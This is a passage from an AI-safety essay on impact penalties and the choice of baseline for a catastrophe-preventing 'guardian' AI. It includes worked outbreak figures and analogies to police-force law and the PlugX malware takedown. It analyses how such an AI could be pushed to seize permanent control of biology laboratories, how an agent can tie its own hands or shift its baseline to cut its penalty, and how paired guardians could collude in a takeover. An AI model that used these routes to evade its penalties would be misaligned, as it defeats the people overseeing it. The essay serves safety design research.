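Even a perfect record of what the agency has done might not be enough to predict how it would respond to a new kind of threat. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines whether observers can predict an AI's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two accounts of the AI's beliefs fit everything it has done, but they predict different treatments for the new patients. Sometimes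 observers can rule out some choices. These results concern AIs that choose the best action given their beliefs. If something similar is true of institutions, an agency's record in ordinary outbreaks could fit two different forecasts of its response to an engineered pathogen, one with a quarantine and one without.

### How courts imagine a reasonable officer

Courts that judge the use of force also have to imagine what someone else would have done. The standard American test comes from the Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Graham, who had diabetes, went to a shop for orange juice to counteract an insulin reaction, saw a long line, and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Other officers then handcuffed Graham and ignored or rebuffed attempts to explain his condition. The Court told the lower courts to reconsider the case by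 asking how the force would have looked to a reasonable officer on the scene.

A court using this test imagines a reasonable officer in the real officer's place, facing the facts as they appeared at the time. POLICE Magazine quotes the relevant facts from the ruling, which include the severity of the crime, whether the suspect is an immediate threat, and whether he is resisting or trying to escape. The real officer's own beliefs don't count, according to FLETC, which trains federal law enforcement officers. Connor may honestly have believed that Graham was a shoplifter, but the court asks whether a reasonable officer could have believed it.

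Designers can treat a guardian the same way by giving the imagined agency the guardian's observations but not its conclusions. The baseline then wouldn't grow if the guardian overestimated a threat, whereas it can when designers use the guardian's own forecast to judge which responses are sufficient.

Because the court asks what a reasonable officer *could* have believed, more than one answer can be acceptable. Designers can allow for this by measuring the distance to the nearest response that a competent institution might have made:

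penalty = λ · min over h in H of d(s, sₕ)

where H is the set of those responses. If some competent agencies would isolate the staff and others wouldn't, the guardian can do either without a penalty. But H has to be fairly narrow. If one agency in fifty would quarantine the city and the designers include its response in H, the guardian can always quarantine the city without a penalty.

Courts must also decide how much of an encounter to consider. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned an officer near Houston who stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill and, two seconds later, fired two shots inside, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, and found the shooting lawful.

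The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and held that courts must also consider what led up to the shooting. Earlier events can help either side. In a previous case, the Court accepted police shots at a car that had almost stopped, partly because the driver had just led officers on a five-minute chase that sometimes exceeded 100 miles an hour.

The lower courts' rule has the same fault as the stepwise inaction baseline. Both accept the present situation as given, even if the officer or the AI created the danger. The Supreme Court did not decide in *Barnes v. Felix* whether it matters that an officer created the danger himself, but a guardian's designers have to decide whether it matters that the AI did.

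Suppose the guardian installs a faulty software update that disables the laboratory's containment. If the baseline starts at the leak, it includes the agency sealing the building, so the guardian can seal it without a penalty. If the baseline starts before the update, it includes no leak, so the guardian incurs a 2-point penalty for sealing the building. The earlier start is better because it gives the guardian a reason to avoid causing a leak. The guardian's reason to stop a leak remains just as strong, since an epidemic would still add 100 points.

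Chang (2022), in *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?*, notes that the Supreme Court gave courts little guidance on how to apply the test in *Graham v. Connor*, and that critics consider the test vague and too deferential to the police. If nobody has specified the imagined officer's training or equipment, each judge has to fill in the details. Designers who used an imagined agency as the baseline would have the same difficulty.

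### Deleting PlugX from other people's computers

An operation against the PlugX malware shows what a real institutional response can involve. According to the Justice Department, hackers sponsored by the Chinese government used a version of PlugX to control infected computers and steal information from them. Courthouse News reports that in September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, discovered the server that controlled the infected machines, and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. Sekoia had also found that whoever controlled the server could order the malware to delete itself.

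The FBI tested the command and, the Justice Department says, confirmed that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect any content from them. In August 2024 the authorities obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last expired, on January 3, 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI then notified the owners through their internet providers. The Record reports that the authorities delayed telling the public until January.

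If designers used this operation as the baseline for similar malware, a guardian could access thousands of private computers without a penalty, provided it only sent the deletion command. It would be penalized for copying files, changing anything else on the computers, keeping a way back in, or leaving the malware in place. Designers who set a limit without a precedent might well have forbidden the whole operation.

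The response also included tests, warrants and notices, but omitting them would hardly change a deviation measure based on the computers. Designers would have to make them requirements that the guardian must meet before or after it acts.

The operation was also slow, with eleven months between the discovery of the server and the first warrant. If a competent institution took that long to respond to malware that erases computers within a day, it would be far too late, and the baseline would include the erased computers.

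### What designers must fix in advance

To forecast an institution's response, designers have to specify which institution they mean, what it knows, how fast it acts and what legal powers it has.

For the laboratory leak, a city's health department might isolate the staff, while a national agency might quarantine the district and an army might surround it. If nobody has chosen among them before the leak, the guardian or its operators can pick whichever would have used the most force. Designers should therefore name an institution for each kind of threat and describe it as it was on a fixed date, since its skills may decline once an AI does its work. They also have to define "competent". A baseline copied from the average agency includes its usual mistakes, but if the baseline comes from the best responses on record, the guardian may fall short of it and still do much better than most agencies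 would.

The agency's information matters because the guardian may be the only one to notice the leak. If the imagined agency knows only what it would have discovered itself, it does nothing until people fall ill. The baseline then includes the epidemic, which again gives the guardian a reason to undo its rescue. Designers can avoid this by assuming that the agency has the guardian's evidence. But if the guardian learned of the leak by reading staff's private messages that the agency could not lawfully have read, the forecast should not give the agency that evidence. Otherwise the guardian would incur no penalty for acting on it.

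If an agency needs three days to decide what to do about a pathogen that will escape in two, the baseline also includes the epidemic. Designers could assume that the agency decides at once, but its decisions are acceptable partly because officials have time to ask for a second opinion and judges can refuse a warrant. A compromise is to assume an immediate decision for measures that are easy to reverse, such as locking a door, and the agency's real pace for everything else. Against malware like PlugX, the guardian could block the controlling server within minutes, then wait for a warrant before changing anything on private computers.

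Governments often give agencies extra powers after declaring an emergency. If the guardian may treat a predicted declaration as a real one, it can act as if it held those powers before anyone grants them. Designers can prevent this by counting only powers already granted.

If designers make all these choices generously, the imagined agency knows everything the guardian knows, acts as fast and has any power it needs. Measuring the guardian against an agency hardly different from itself would restrain it very little. If designers make the choices strictly, the agency learns of the leak too late to do anything, and the result is close to the inaction baseline. The institutional baseline is useful only between these extremes, and designers have to find the right point for each kind of threat.

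### Mistakes, fast threats and threats without precedent

An institution's mistakes become part of the baseline. Suppose the agency would quarantine the whole city, with a footprint of 8 units, when sealing the building would be enough. A guardian that quarantines the city then scores 10, while one that only seals the building scores at most 4, so the penalty pushes the guardian towards the agency's overreaction. Designers can correct this by adding the necessity rule, so that any smaller response that would also work counts as part of the baseline.

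Abuse is harder to correct. If the police in some city routinely use more force than the law allows, a model that learns from their conduct will learn to expect excessive force too. Designers could train it only on cases courts have approved, but this helps little if courts are as deferential to the police as the critics Chang mentions believe.

Institutions also fail, so suppose the agency would stop the leak only 70% of the time. If designers compare probabilities and count an epidemic as 100 units, a guardian that always stops the leak gets a penalty of 30 units for the extra 30 percentage points. They can remove this penalty by comparing the guardian with the agency only in cases where the agency succeeds, as long as those cases aren't rare accidents that the guardian would then have a reason to imitate.

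Some threats are too fast for any human response. *Graham v. Connor* allows for the quick decisions that, in FindLaw's summary, officers must make in tense and uncertain situations, but a fast attack on a computer network may leave less time than a person needs to read a warning. Institutions handle some of these threats with automatic rules written in advance. Power grids disconnect a line when the current gets too high, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. For a very fast threat, designers could use the automatic rule that a competent institution would have installed as the baseline. Such a rule is usually crude, but people can examine it before a threat occurs.

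This baseline is hardest to set for threats that no institution has faced. Designers could run a realistic exercise with experienced officials and record their choices. This would give some evidence about the new case, though officials may behave differently when lives are at risk. The guardian could also consult its operators whenever its best plan is far from anything a competent institution would do. This follows a suggestion by Lindner and colleagues to treat a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback.

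This baseline also gives the guardian little reason to use methods that no institution would think of, even if they are better. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal, which they expect to give decent superhuman performance but not the best possible. This limit may be acceptable for a guardian. In the laboratory example, the agency already has adequate methods, and the guardian mainly helps by noticing the fault in time. The limit is much more serious if the threat is another AI that can outwit every human institution.

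### Whether this baseline gives up objectivity

Shah has argued that an impact measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values), safe (preventing every catastrophic outcome) and useful (leaving the AI able to do worthwhile things) all at once. He thinks existing measures are designed to be objective and safe, usually with little attention to usefulness, and he expects a strong trade-off.

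The trade-off between objectivity, safety and usefulness is especially hard to avoid for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes. An impact measure that doesn't depend on human values and rules out every change as large as a catastrophe also rules out preventing an epidemic. The institutional baseline lets the AI be useful, but it makes the measure much less objective. People have to judge which institution is competent, what it may know and how fast it should act, and safety then depends on how well they judge.

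The baseline is still partly objective. Once people have made these judgements, outsiders can use the agency's plans and record to check whether it would have closed the other laboratories. The legal test for police force is objective in a similarly limited sense. FLETC calls it objective because the court ignores what the accused officer personally believed, although the judge still has to decide what is reasonable. For an AI whose own judgement people don't yet trust, this may be the kind of objectivity that matters most.

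Turner is more hopeful about using a measure without human values to stop an AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. He thinks a clean solution to that problem, if there is one, won't need to distinguish between kinds of change, although preventing all the smaller side effects that people would mind would require that distinction. If he is right, designers could limit a guardian's power with a value-free measure and use the institutional baseline for everything else. But sealing a building and quarantining a city are also uses of power, so the limit would have to be loose enough to allow them.

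Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, doubts that an objective measure of impact would identify the outcomes people should fear. In remarks that TurnTrout quotes, he describes a future in which AI makes the world change faster and faster until people can no longer steer it, and asks in what sense this involves more objective impact than the outcomes people intend. The same question arises in the laboratory example, where closing every similar laboratory has barely more impact than sealing the building when both are measured against inaction. But if the guardian also keeps control of those laboratories, people have lost the power to decide what happens in them. That loss counts as impact under the institutional baseline, because a competent agency would have let the laboratories reopen under their own managers.

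## Four baselines applied to one emergency

Suppose an outbreak is about to start at the laboratory and would change the world by 1,000 units. The guardian earns 200 points if the outbreak never happens. These figures are illustrative, since no published study provides any, and they replace the smaller numbers used for the laboratory so far.

The guardian can do nothing, or it can take one of four measures. Each measure includes the ones above it in the table, so a guardian that quarantines the city has also closed the laboratory and limited travel.

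| Measure | Footprint | Chance of stopping the outbreak | Expected reward | Expected size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Close the laboratory | 5 | 0.90 | 180 | 100 |
| Add travel limits | 30 | 0.95 | 190 | 50 |
| Add a city quarantine | 65 | 0.99 | 198 | 10 |
| Add permanent control of all biology laboratories | 400 | 0.999 | 199.8 | 1 |

The deviation from a baseline is the change in the outbreak's expected size plus the change in footprint. Both count as positive, whichever way they go:

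deviation = |difference in expected outbreak| + |difference in footprint|

score = 200 · P(outbreak stopped) − λ · deviation

The guardian gets the reward only if the outbreak never happens, so it gains nothing by stopping the outbreak and then undoing the rescue. Most people would probably accept a closed laboratory, travel limits or even a quarantine. The designers want the penalty to keep the guardian from taking permanent control of every biology laboratory for another 0.9 percentage points of safety.

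### Whether averting the outbreak should count

Designers first have to decide whether preventing a harm counts as impact. TurnTrout quotes Victoria Krakovna's complaint that some measures penalize an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one, though breaking it is clearly worse. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, if the AI running the plant found a free way to take carbon dioxide out of the air, it ought to use it, but an impact penalty would discourage it. The opposing argument, about shutdown, is that an agent that isn't penalized for its gains has no reason to leave its off-switch alone. Krakovna and colleagues accept both points, and write that penalizing gains as well as losses can do more to keep an agent from making desirable changes.

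The measured impact of a response depends heavily on the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, with the averted outbreak counted, closing the laboratory has a deviation of 905, because it cuts the outbreak's expected size by 900 units and has a footprint of 5. Travel limits bring the deviation to 980, the quarantine to 1,055 and permanent control to 1,399.

The guardian prefers a larger measure to a smaller one when

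λ < (extra reward) / (extra deviation)

Closing the laboratory earns 180 points and adds 905 units of impact, so the guardian does it only if λ is below 180/905, or about 0.199. Above that, it lets the outbreak happen. Travel limits add 10 points and 75 more units, so the guardian imposes them only if λ is below 0.133. The quarantine adds 8 points and another 75 units, so its threshold is 0.107. Permanent control adds only 1.8 points and 344 units, so the guardian takes control only if λ is below 0.0052.

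If the deviation excludes the averted outbreak, only the footprints remain, which are 5, 30, 65 and 400 units. The guardian then closes the laboratory at any λ below 36, adds travel limits below 0.4 and the quarantine below 0.23, and takes permanent control below 0.0054.

So the dispute mainly affects whether the guardian defends anyone. Counting the averted outbreak makes the highest λ at which it will act about 180 times smaller, but the highest λ at which it will seize the laboratories barely changes, from 0.0054 to 0.0052. Quarantining the city already averts 990 of the 1,000 units. Permanent control averts only 9 more, while its footprint is 335 units larger. Designers who count the averted outbreak to discourage a takeover therefore get almost no extra protection in this example, and they make a rescue much harder to get.

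The difficulty grows with the threat. Suppose the designers count the averted outbreak in the deviation and set λ at 0.05, at which the guardian quarantines the city. If a pathogen ten times as bad then appears, with the same reward for stopping it, closing the laboratory would have a deviation of 9,005 units and a penalty of 450 points, so the guardian does nothing. If the designers raise the reward tenfold as well, the guardian acts again, but it now takes permanent control at any λ below 0.042 instead of 0.0052. The highest λ at which the guardian acts was 38 times the λ below which it takes control in the original outbreak, but is less than 5 times as high in the larger one. If the deviation had left out the averted outbreak, the guardian would have quarantined the city in both cases without any change to λ or the reward.

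### Finding a usable λ against inaction

Even with the original outbreak, each mild measure is the best choice only in a narrow range of λ. Travel limits are best between 0.107 and 0.133, and closing the laboratory is best between 0.133 and 0.199. Above 0.199 the guardian lets the pathogen out, so the designers can't simply choose a high λ for safety.

Designers could start with a high penalty strength and work down, but the size of the steps matters. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty strength by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300, each roughly three times the one before. A designer who worked down through those values here would see the guardian do nothing at 0.3 and quarantine a whole city at 0.1, but would never see it just close the laboratory, which stops the outbreak nine times in ten.

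The guardian chooses the quarantine over a much wider range of λ, from 0.107 down to 0.0052, which gives the designers some room before it takes permanent control. They have this room only because the quarantine works so well. If the guardian could not quarantine the city, its next step after travel limits would be permanent control, which would add 9.8 points for 419 units. It would then take control at any λ below 0.023, more than four times the 0.0052 threshold that applies when it can quarantine.

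### Baselines in which somebody acts

If the designers use the minimal-response baseline and require a 0.90 chance of success, the baseline is the closed laboratory. Doing nothing now has a deviation of 905 units, because the outbreak is 900 units larger than in the baseline and the laboratory is open. Closing the laboratory has a deviation of zero. Travel limits have a deviation of 75 units, the quarantine 150 and permanent control 494.

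The guardian now closes the laboratory at every λ above 0.133. As λ falls, it adds travel limits at 0.133, the quarantine at 0.107, and permanent control at 0.0052. These thresholds are the same as under the inaction baseline, but there is no longer a range in which the guardian does nothing.

The 75 units for travel limits include 50 for averting more of the outbreak than the baseline does, so the guardian is still penalized for being safer than required. The designers could leave out those 50 units. Travel limits would then count as 25 units and raise the guardian's score when λ is below 0.4. Or the designers could award the full 200 points for any measure that reaches the required chance, as in the earlier example of this baseline. Extra safety would then add no points, and the guardian would close the laboratory and do nothing more at every λ above zero.

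If the designers require a chance of 0.98, closing the laboratory and limiting travel both fall short, and the quarantine becomes the baseline. The guardian imposes it at every λ above 0.0052. At a λ of 0.15, for instance, it confines a city, whereas under the inaction baseline it would only have closed the laboratory.

If the designers raise the safety requirement by only 1.5 percentage points, to 0.995, only permanent control qualifies. Permanent control then becomes the baseline, so its deviation is zero and the guardian takes over the world's biology laboratories at every λ. Stopping at the quarantine would now incur a penalty of 344 units. Raising λ makes this worse, because it strengthens the guardian's incentive to take control.

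An error in the forecast can have the same effect. Suppose the required chance is 0.98, and the guardian estimates that the quarantine would work 97.9% of the time when the true figure is 99%. The quarantine no longer qualifies, and permanent control incurs no penalty. When the required chance is close to what the last tolerable measure can deliver, a mistake of about one percentage point can make the penalty require a takeover that it would otherwise rule out. Designers can prevent this by excluding permanent control from the list, whatever its chance of success.

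Now suppose the baseline is a health agency's response, which would close the laboratory and impose travel limits. Travel limits then have a deviation of zero. Closing the laboratory without travel limits deviates by 75 units, because the expected outbreak is 50 units larger and the footprint is 25 units smaller. The quarantine also deviates by 75 units, and permanent control by 419. The guardian imposes travel limits when λ is above 0.107, quarantines the city when λ is between 0.0052 and 0.107, and takes permanent control when λ is below 0.0052.

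Here the penalty makes the guardian do more than close the laboratory, the smallest measure with a 0.90 chance of preventing the epidemic. A designer who thinks closing the laboratory is enough will see the travel limits as an overreaction that the guardian copied from the agency, while someone who thinks a one-in-ten chance of an epidemic is too high will welcome them. The calculation can't settle this disagreement, which is about how much safety is worth 25 units of disruption.

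### The baseline as a floor

The same three values of λ, 0.133, 0.107 and 0.0052, recur because changing the baseline from inaction to the closed laboratory lowers the deviation of the quarantine and every larger measure by the same amount, 905. The quarantine's deviation, for example, falls from 1,055 to 150. The guardian chooses between two measures by comparing the difference in reward with the difference in deviation, and subtracting 905 from both deviations doesn't change the difference between them.

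The guardian never chooses a measure smaller than the baseline, whatever the value of λ, because it earns less than the baseline measure and also incurs a penalty for falling short.

In this example, the baseline sets the least that the guardian will do, and λ sets how far above that minimum it will go. As λ falls, the guardian moves through the measures above the minimum in the same order under every baseline. A baseline makes it prefer permanent control to the quarantine only if the baseline itself includes permanent control.

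A very strong penalty therefore has a different result under each baseline. At a λ of 10, any deviation outweighs any reward, so the guardian reproduces the baseline as closely as it can. If the baseline is inaction, it does nothing and the outbreak happens. If the baseline is a minimal response with a required chance of 0.90, it closes the laboratory, and if the baseline is the agency, it imposes travel limits. A high λ is a cautious setting for an ordinary AI, since the worst result is usually a useless machine. For a guardian, it is safe only if the baseline is a decent response to the emergency, and it is ruinous if the baseline is an epidemic or a takeover.

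### When the institution is too slow

Suppose the agency takes a month to notice a leak that becomes an outbreak within days, and by then does not try to stop it. The baseline then includes the whole outbreak and no measures against it. The deviations are again 905, 980, 1,055 and 1,399, and the guardian again does nothing if λ is above 0.199.

An agency that acts too late can make an odder baseline. Suppose it imposes its travel limits after the pathogen has already spread, so that the baseline contains the full outbreak and 30 units of useless disruption. Doing nothing is then 30 units from the baseline, closing the laboratory 925 and travel limits 950. Relative to closing the laboratory, travel limits add 10 points for only 25 more units, because the baseline already includes the agency's pointless restrictions and the guardian gets closer to it by imposing its own. As λ falls below about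 0.207, the guardian switches straight from doing nothing to limiting travel, and it never chooses to close the laboratory alone. The designers can avoid this by assuming that the agency acts in time.

### Stepwise inaction, for a single act

If the designers use the stepwise inaction baseline and compare the two worlds immediately after the act, the outbreak hasn't started in either, so only the footprint counts. The deviations are 5, 30, 65 and 400, the same as when the averted outbreak didn't count. The guardian acts at any λ below 36 and takes control only below 0.0054, so the designers have a wide range of λ in which it acts without taking control.

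The drawback is that delayed harm isn't penalized either, as with the vase dropped from a high-rise. Suppose that closing the laboratory also stops its water treatment. A week later, contaminated water will reach the river and do 300 units of damage unless the guardian restarts the pumps, which counts as 1 unit. The guardian receives no penalty for the contamination but would receive a penalty of λ for restarting the pumps, so it leaves them off whenever λ is above zero.

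Inaction rollouts, which forecast what follows if the guardian does nothing more, include the delayed effects again. If the forecast starts from a closed laboratory, the outbreak's expected size is 100 instead of 1,000. Without the water problem, the four measures would again have deviations of 905, 980, 1,055 and 1,399. All the figures for the inaction baseline apply to a single act.

The rollouts also include the river, but the guardian faces the same problem as the shopper who has left the front door open. Closing the laboratory now has a deviation of 1,205, whether or not the guardian means to restart the pumps, and restarting them afterwards would add another 301. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a list of situations for checking whether a penalty gives the intended behaviour, includes a case with the same structure. An AI has almost finished building a nuclear power plant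 that will soon run, but it hasn't yet added the safety features. A penalty measured against stepwise inaction discourages it from adding them, because the plant would release radiation if the AI did nothing more.

The guardian would restart the pumps under the ordinary inaction baseline, because a closed laboratory with a clean river is 906 units from that baseline, while a closed laboratory with a poisoned river is 1,205 units away. It would also restart them under the minimal-response baseline, because the response with the smallest footprint includes working water treatment.

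### Budgets

Designers can cap the deviation instead of penalizing each unit of it. Lindner and colleagues link the two methods by reading λ as the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint, the penalty per unit at which an agent free to exceed the limit would choose to stay within it. In this example, a cap of 1,055 units of deviation from inaction and a λ of 0.05 both lead to the quarantine.

When impact is measured against inaction, the guardian needs a cap of at least 905 units to defend anyone. With a cap of 905 it can close the laboratory, with 980 it can add travel limits, and with 1,055 it can add the quarantine. Permanent control needs 1,399, so a cap of 1,055 appears to rule it out.

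It does so only during the emergency. In a quiet year, the inaction baseline contains no outbreak, and taking permanent control of the laboratories produces a deviation of roughly 400 units. The guardian can take control and still have about 650 units left under the cap. It also has a reason to, because control makes every future outbreak less likely. A cap large enough to allow a rescue therefore also allows a takeover when there is no outbreak. A penalty per unit of deviation handles this case better. At a λ of 0.05, the penalty for taking control is at least 20 points, and if the chance of an outbreak is 1%, taking control can't add more than 2 points to the expected reward.

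When impact is measured against the minimal response with a required chance of 0.90, the guardian can defend people even with a cap of zero. It must then close the laboratory, because doing nothing would use 905 units. A cap of 75 allows travel limits, a cap of 150 allows the quarantine, and permanent control needs 494. In a quiet year, when the minimal response is to do nothing, a cap of 150 is well below the 400 units needed for a takeover. When impact is measured against the agency that imposes travel limits, a cap of zero produces travel limits, the quarantine needs 75 units, and permanent control needs 419.

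A cap of exactly zero wouldn't work in practice, because the guardian can't reproduce a forecast perfectly and would exceed the cap by accident. But the designers could set the cap slightly above the forecast's ordinary error, which leaves the guardian far less budget to misuse than a cap of 905 does. The exception is a required chance of 0.995, where permanent control needs no budget and any cap below 344 units forbids the guardian to stop at the quarantine.

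With stepwise inaction and rollouts, a cap on each act's penalty allows all four measures, because each new baseline includes the earlier ones. Under a cap of 905 units, the guardian can close the laboratory with a penalty of 905, then limit travel with a penalty of 75, quarantine the city with a penalty of 75 and take permanent control with a penalty of 344. The same cap against the ordinary inaction baseline would stop the guardian after it closed the laboratory.

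### The figures side by side

The table gives the deviation of each measure under each baseline. A very strong penalty drives the guardian to the measure whose deviation is zero. The last column gives the value of λ below which the guardian takes permanent control.

| Baseline | Do nothing | Close laboratory | Travel limits | Quarantine | Permanent control | Takes control if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
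| Inaction | 0 | 905 | 980 | 1,055 | 1,399 | 0.0052 |
| Inaction, averted outbreak not counted | 0 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 400 | 0.0054 |
| Stepwise inaction, one act, no rollouts | 0 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 400 | 0.0054 |
| Stepwise inaction, one act, with rollouts | 0 | 905 | 980 | 1,055 | 1,399 | 0.0052 |
| Minimal response, required chance 0.90 | 905 | 0 | 75 | 150 | 494 | 0.0052 |
| Minimal response, required chance 0.98 | 1,055 | 150 | 75 | 0 | 344 | 0.0052 |
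| Minimal response, required chance 0.995 | 1,399 | 494 | 419 | 344 | 0 | any value |
| Institution that limits travel | 980 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 419 | 0.0052 |
| Institution too slow to act | 0 | 905 | 980 | 1,055 | 1,399 | 0.0052 |

### What changes if the deviations don't add up

Some of these results would hold for almost any measure of deviation. If the measure is zero for the baseline and positive for everything else, a strong enough penalty makes the AI choose the baseline. Permanent control incurs no penalty when it is the baseline, because its deviation is then zero. If an institution takes no action, using it as the baseline always gives the same results as using inaction, because the two baselines are the same world.

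The near-constant last column is different, because it depends on adding the two parts of the deviation together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using the largest single difference between two worlds. Applied here, the deviation would be the change in the outbreak or the change in footprint, whichever is greater. Against inaction, the outbreak is always the greater, so the four deviations are 900, 950, 990 and 999. Each is 1,000 times the chance of success, and the reward is 200 times the chance of success, so

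score = P(outbreak stopped) · (200 − 1,000λ)

If λ is above 0.2, every measure has a negative score and the guardian does nothing. If λ is below 0.2, it chooses the measure with the highest chance of success, which is permanent control. No value of λ makes it stop at closing the laboratory, limiting travel or quarantining the city.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer who keeps lowering λ might skip past the safe range. If impact is measured as the largest difference from the inaction baseline, there is no safe range.

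The same measure works much better with a baseline that contains a rescue. If the baseline is the closed laboratory, the largest difference is 50 units for travel limits, 90 for the quarantine and 395 for permanent control, because the footprint of permanent control is now larger than the small change in the outbreak. The guardian closes the laboratory when λ is above 0.2, quarantines the city when λ is between 0.0059 and 0.2, and takes control only when λ is below 0.0059. It still skips the travel limits. Changing to this baseline lowers the λ at which the guardian takes control by a factor of more than 30, whereas the choice of baseline made no difference to the takeover when the designers added the two parts.

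Adding outbreaks and footprints also requires a common unit, which the designers have to choose. If they count each unit of footprint ten times, permanent control deviates from inaction by 4,999 and the quarantine by 1,640. The guardian then takes control only when λ is below about 0.0005, a tenth of the earlier value, but it still closes the laboratory at any λ below 0.19. In this example, the choice of how much a lost freedom weighs against a case of disease does more to prevent a takeover than switching from inaction to either of the baselines in which somebody acts.

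The fixed order of the measures also depends on each one including the ones before it. Suppose the guardian had another option, closing the laboratory and screening travellers for infection, which would work 95% of the time, like the travel limits, but with a footprint of 20 units instead of 30. Against inaction, the guardian prefers screening at every λ, because its deviation is 970 instead of 980. Against the agency that limits travel, it prefers travel limits, because they are already in the baseline. If the designers count the changes one by one, screening is 40 units away from that baseline, 15 for the checks that the agency wouldn't have made and 25 for the missing travel limits. Under the minimal-response baseline with a required chance of 0.95, screening is itself the baseline and the travel limits are 40 units away. In real emergencies, each possible response rarely includes all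 the smaller ones, so the choice of baseline can decide which kind of defence people get as well as how much.

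## Whether the AI can shift its own baseline

A baseline restrains a guardian only if the guardian can't move it. In the outbreak example, permanent control of the laboratories is at least 344 units from every baseline that doesn't already include it. If the guardian can make permanent control part of the baseline, it can take over without a penalty, however high λ is. A baseline can also move without anyone intending it, because people and institutions change once an AI does their work.

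### An agent that ties its own hands

Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, looks for the cause of the time-inconsistency he had found in impact penalties shortly before. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. People do this when they hide their cigarettes because they expect to be tempted, but Armstrong's agent does it without expecting any temptation.

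His example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward the first time it steps on a blue button. The designers use attainable utility with the stepwise inaction baseline, and the only other goal in the collection is to step on a red button. The robot incurs a penalty whenever it moves nearer to the red button or further from it, because this changes its ability to reach that button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps. It starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it, and ends seven steps away.

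Suppose the blue button is worth 1 point, each step of delay lowers a reward by 10%, and λ is 1. Being able to reach the red button in seven steps is worth about 0.48, and in three steps about 0.73. On the direct route, the robot is penalized for this difference of 0.25 on the way in and again on the way out. The blue button is eight steps away, so it is worth 0.43. After the total penalty of 0.50, the robot scores −0.07 and does better to stay where it is.

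Now suppose the robot can switch off its own ability to move south for the next 14 turns, without using up a turn. The last step to the red button is a step south, so the robot can't reach it before turn 15, wherever it walks in the meantime. Switching off the move brings a single penalty of 0.27. After that, no step towards the blue button changes how soon the robot could reach the red one, so it walks to the blue button without further penalty and scores 0.16. The lock only prevents a move that the robot would not have made anyway.

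Anyone who controlled such a lock could demand almost 0.16 points from the robot in exchange for it. Armstrong worries about this kind of loss, in which others take reward from a time-inconsistent agent and give it nothing useful in return.

Armstrong found the same fault in the inaction and starting-state baselines, so it doesn't arise just because the stepwise baseline changes at every step. In both, the comparison robot never moves, so it stays seven steps from the red button. The real robot is penalized whenever it comes closer than that, so it would accept a small loss to make sure it couldn't reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

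Armstrong attributes the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on what the agent could achieve if it chose its best actions from now on, so the agent can change its penalty by removing some of those actions. If the measure compared only facts about the world, such as which vases are intact, the penalty would be an ordinary reward that depends on the state of the world, and the agent would have no reason to restrict itself under any of the three baselines. Armstrong qualifies this, noting that an agent could keep all its actions and still restrict itself by entering a situation where moving south has the same effect as standing still.

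A guardian could do this on a larger scale. Suppose that taking over the laboratory's controls also gives it access to the city's water system. This access counts as a gain in power, so the guardian can lower its penalty by first cutting its own connection to the water system for a month. People might welcome this, since it leaves the guardian with less power. But the guardian could also cut its connection to the hospitals, which it would need if the pathogen got out. Its penalty would then be low even though it was less able to do its job.

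### Two guardians that count on each other

Yudkowsky describes a problem that he credits to Armstrong. Two AIs share a task, and if either does nothing, the other does the whole job in almost exactly the same way. Each therefore calculates that its own impact is close to zero, though their combined impact may be very large.

A guardian is likely to be in this position, because engineers normally give critical systems a backup. Suppose an identical second guardian takes over whenever the first fails to respond to a leak, and the designers use the inaction baseline with λ at 0.05. In the outbreak example, a lone guardian would quarantine the city. But if the first guardian expects its backup to take permanent control of every biology laboratory, its baseline already includes that control. Taking control then scores 199.8, and stopping at the quarantine scores 180.8. The backup gets the same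 figures if it expects the same of the first guardian.

If each guardian expected the other to stop at the quarantine, both would do so. The choice between a quarantine and a takeover now depends on what each guardian expects of the other, not on the penalty. Identical copies that expect to act alike would choose the takeover, because it earns 1.8 points more than the quarantine and neither would incur a penalty for it. Raising λ doesn't help, because above 0.199 each guardian does best by matching whatever it expects the other to do, including nothing while the outbreak happens.

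The same problem arises if there is no backup but the operators would switch on a replacement. A promise to wait three months before doing so might not solve it, because both AIs could prepare something that takes effect after four months, when the world would look the same whether or not the first AI had run. If the operators promised to use a different kind of AI that would handle leaks safely, people might as well use that AI from the start. If the different AI would cause a catastrophe, the guardian would be penalized for avoiding one.

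Armstrong and Levinstein mention a related risk, that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. They call this a patch, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they can no longer see why it is unsafe, which may be long before it is safe. If people have built and registered the guardians, designers can more simply make the forecast with the guardian and all its backups switched off. Permanent control then has a deviation of 1,399 units again, whichever guardian takes it.

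A human agency that is ready to act has the same effect as a backup. If the agency would notice the leak in time, close the laboratory and limit travel, those measures would happen even if the guardian did nothing, so the guardian can take them without a penalty. In this case, the inaction baseline is already the same as the institutional baseline. This is mostly harmless, because officials decide for their own reasons and their response doesn't grow to match the guardian's plans.

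It is less harmless when the officials use AI. If they follow the advice of a system built like the guardian, the imagined agency does whatever the guardian would do, and the two are in the same position as the pair of copies. Designers should therefore keep the officials in the forecast but remove every AI like the guardian, including those that advise the officials. Few agencies are likely to have a record of how they would manage without such tools.

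### Building a helper

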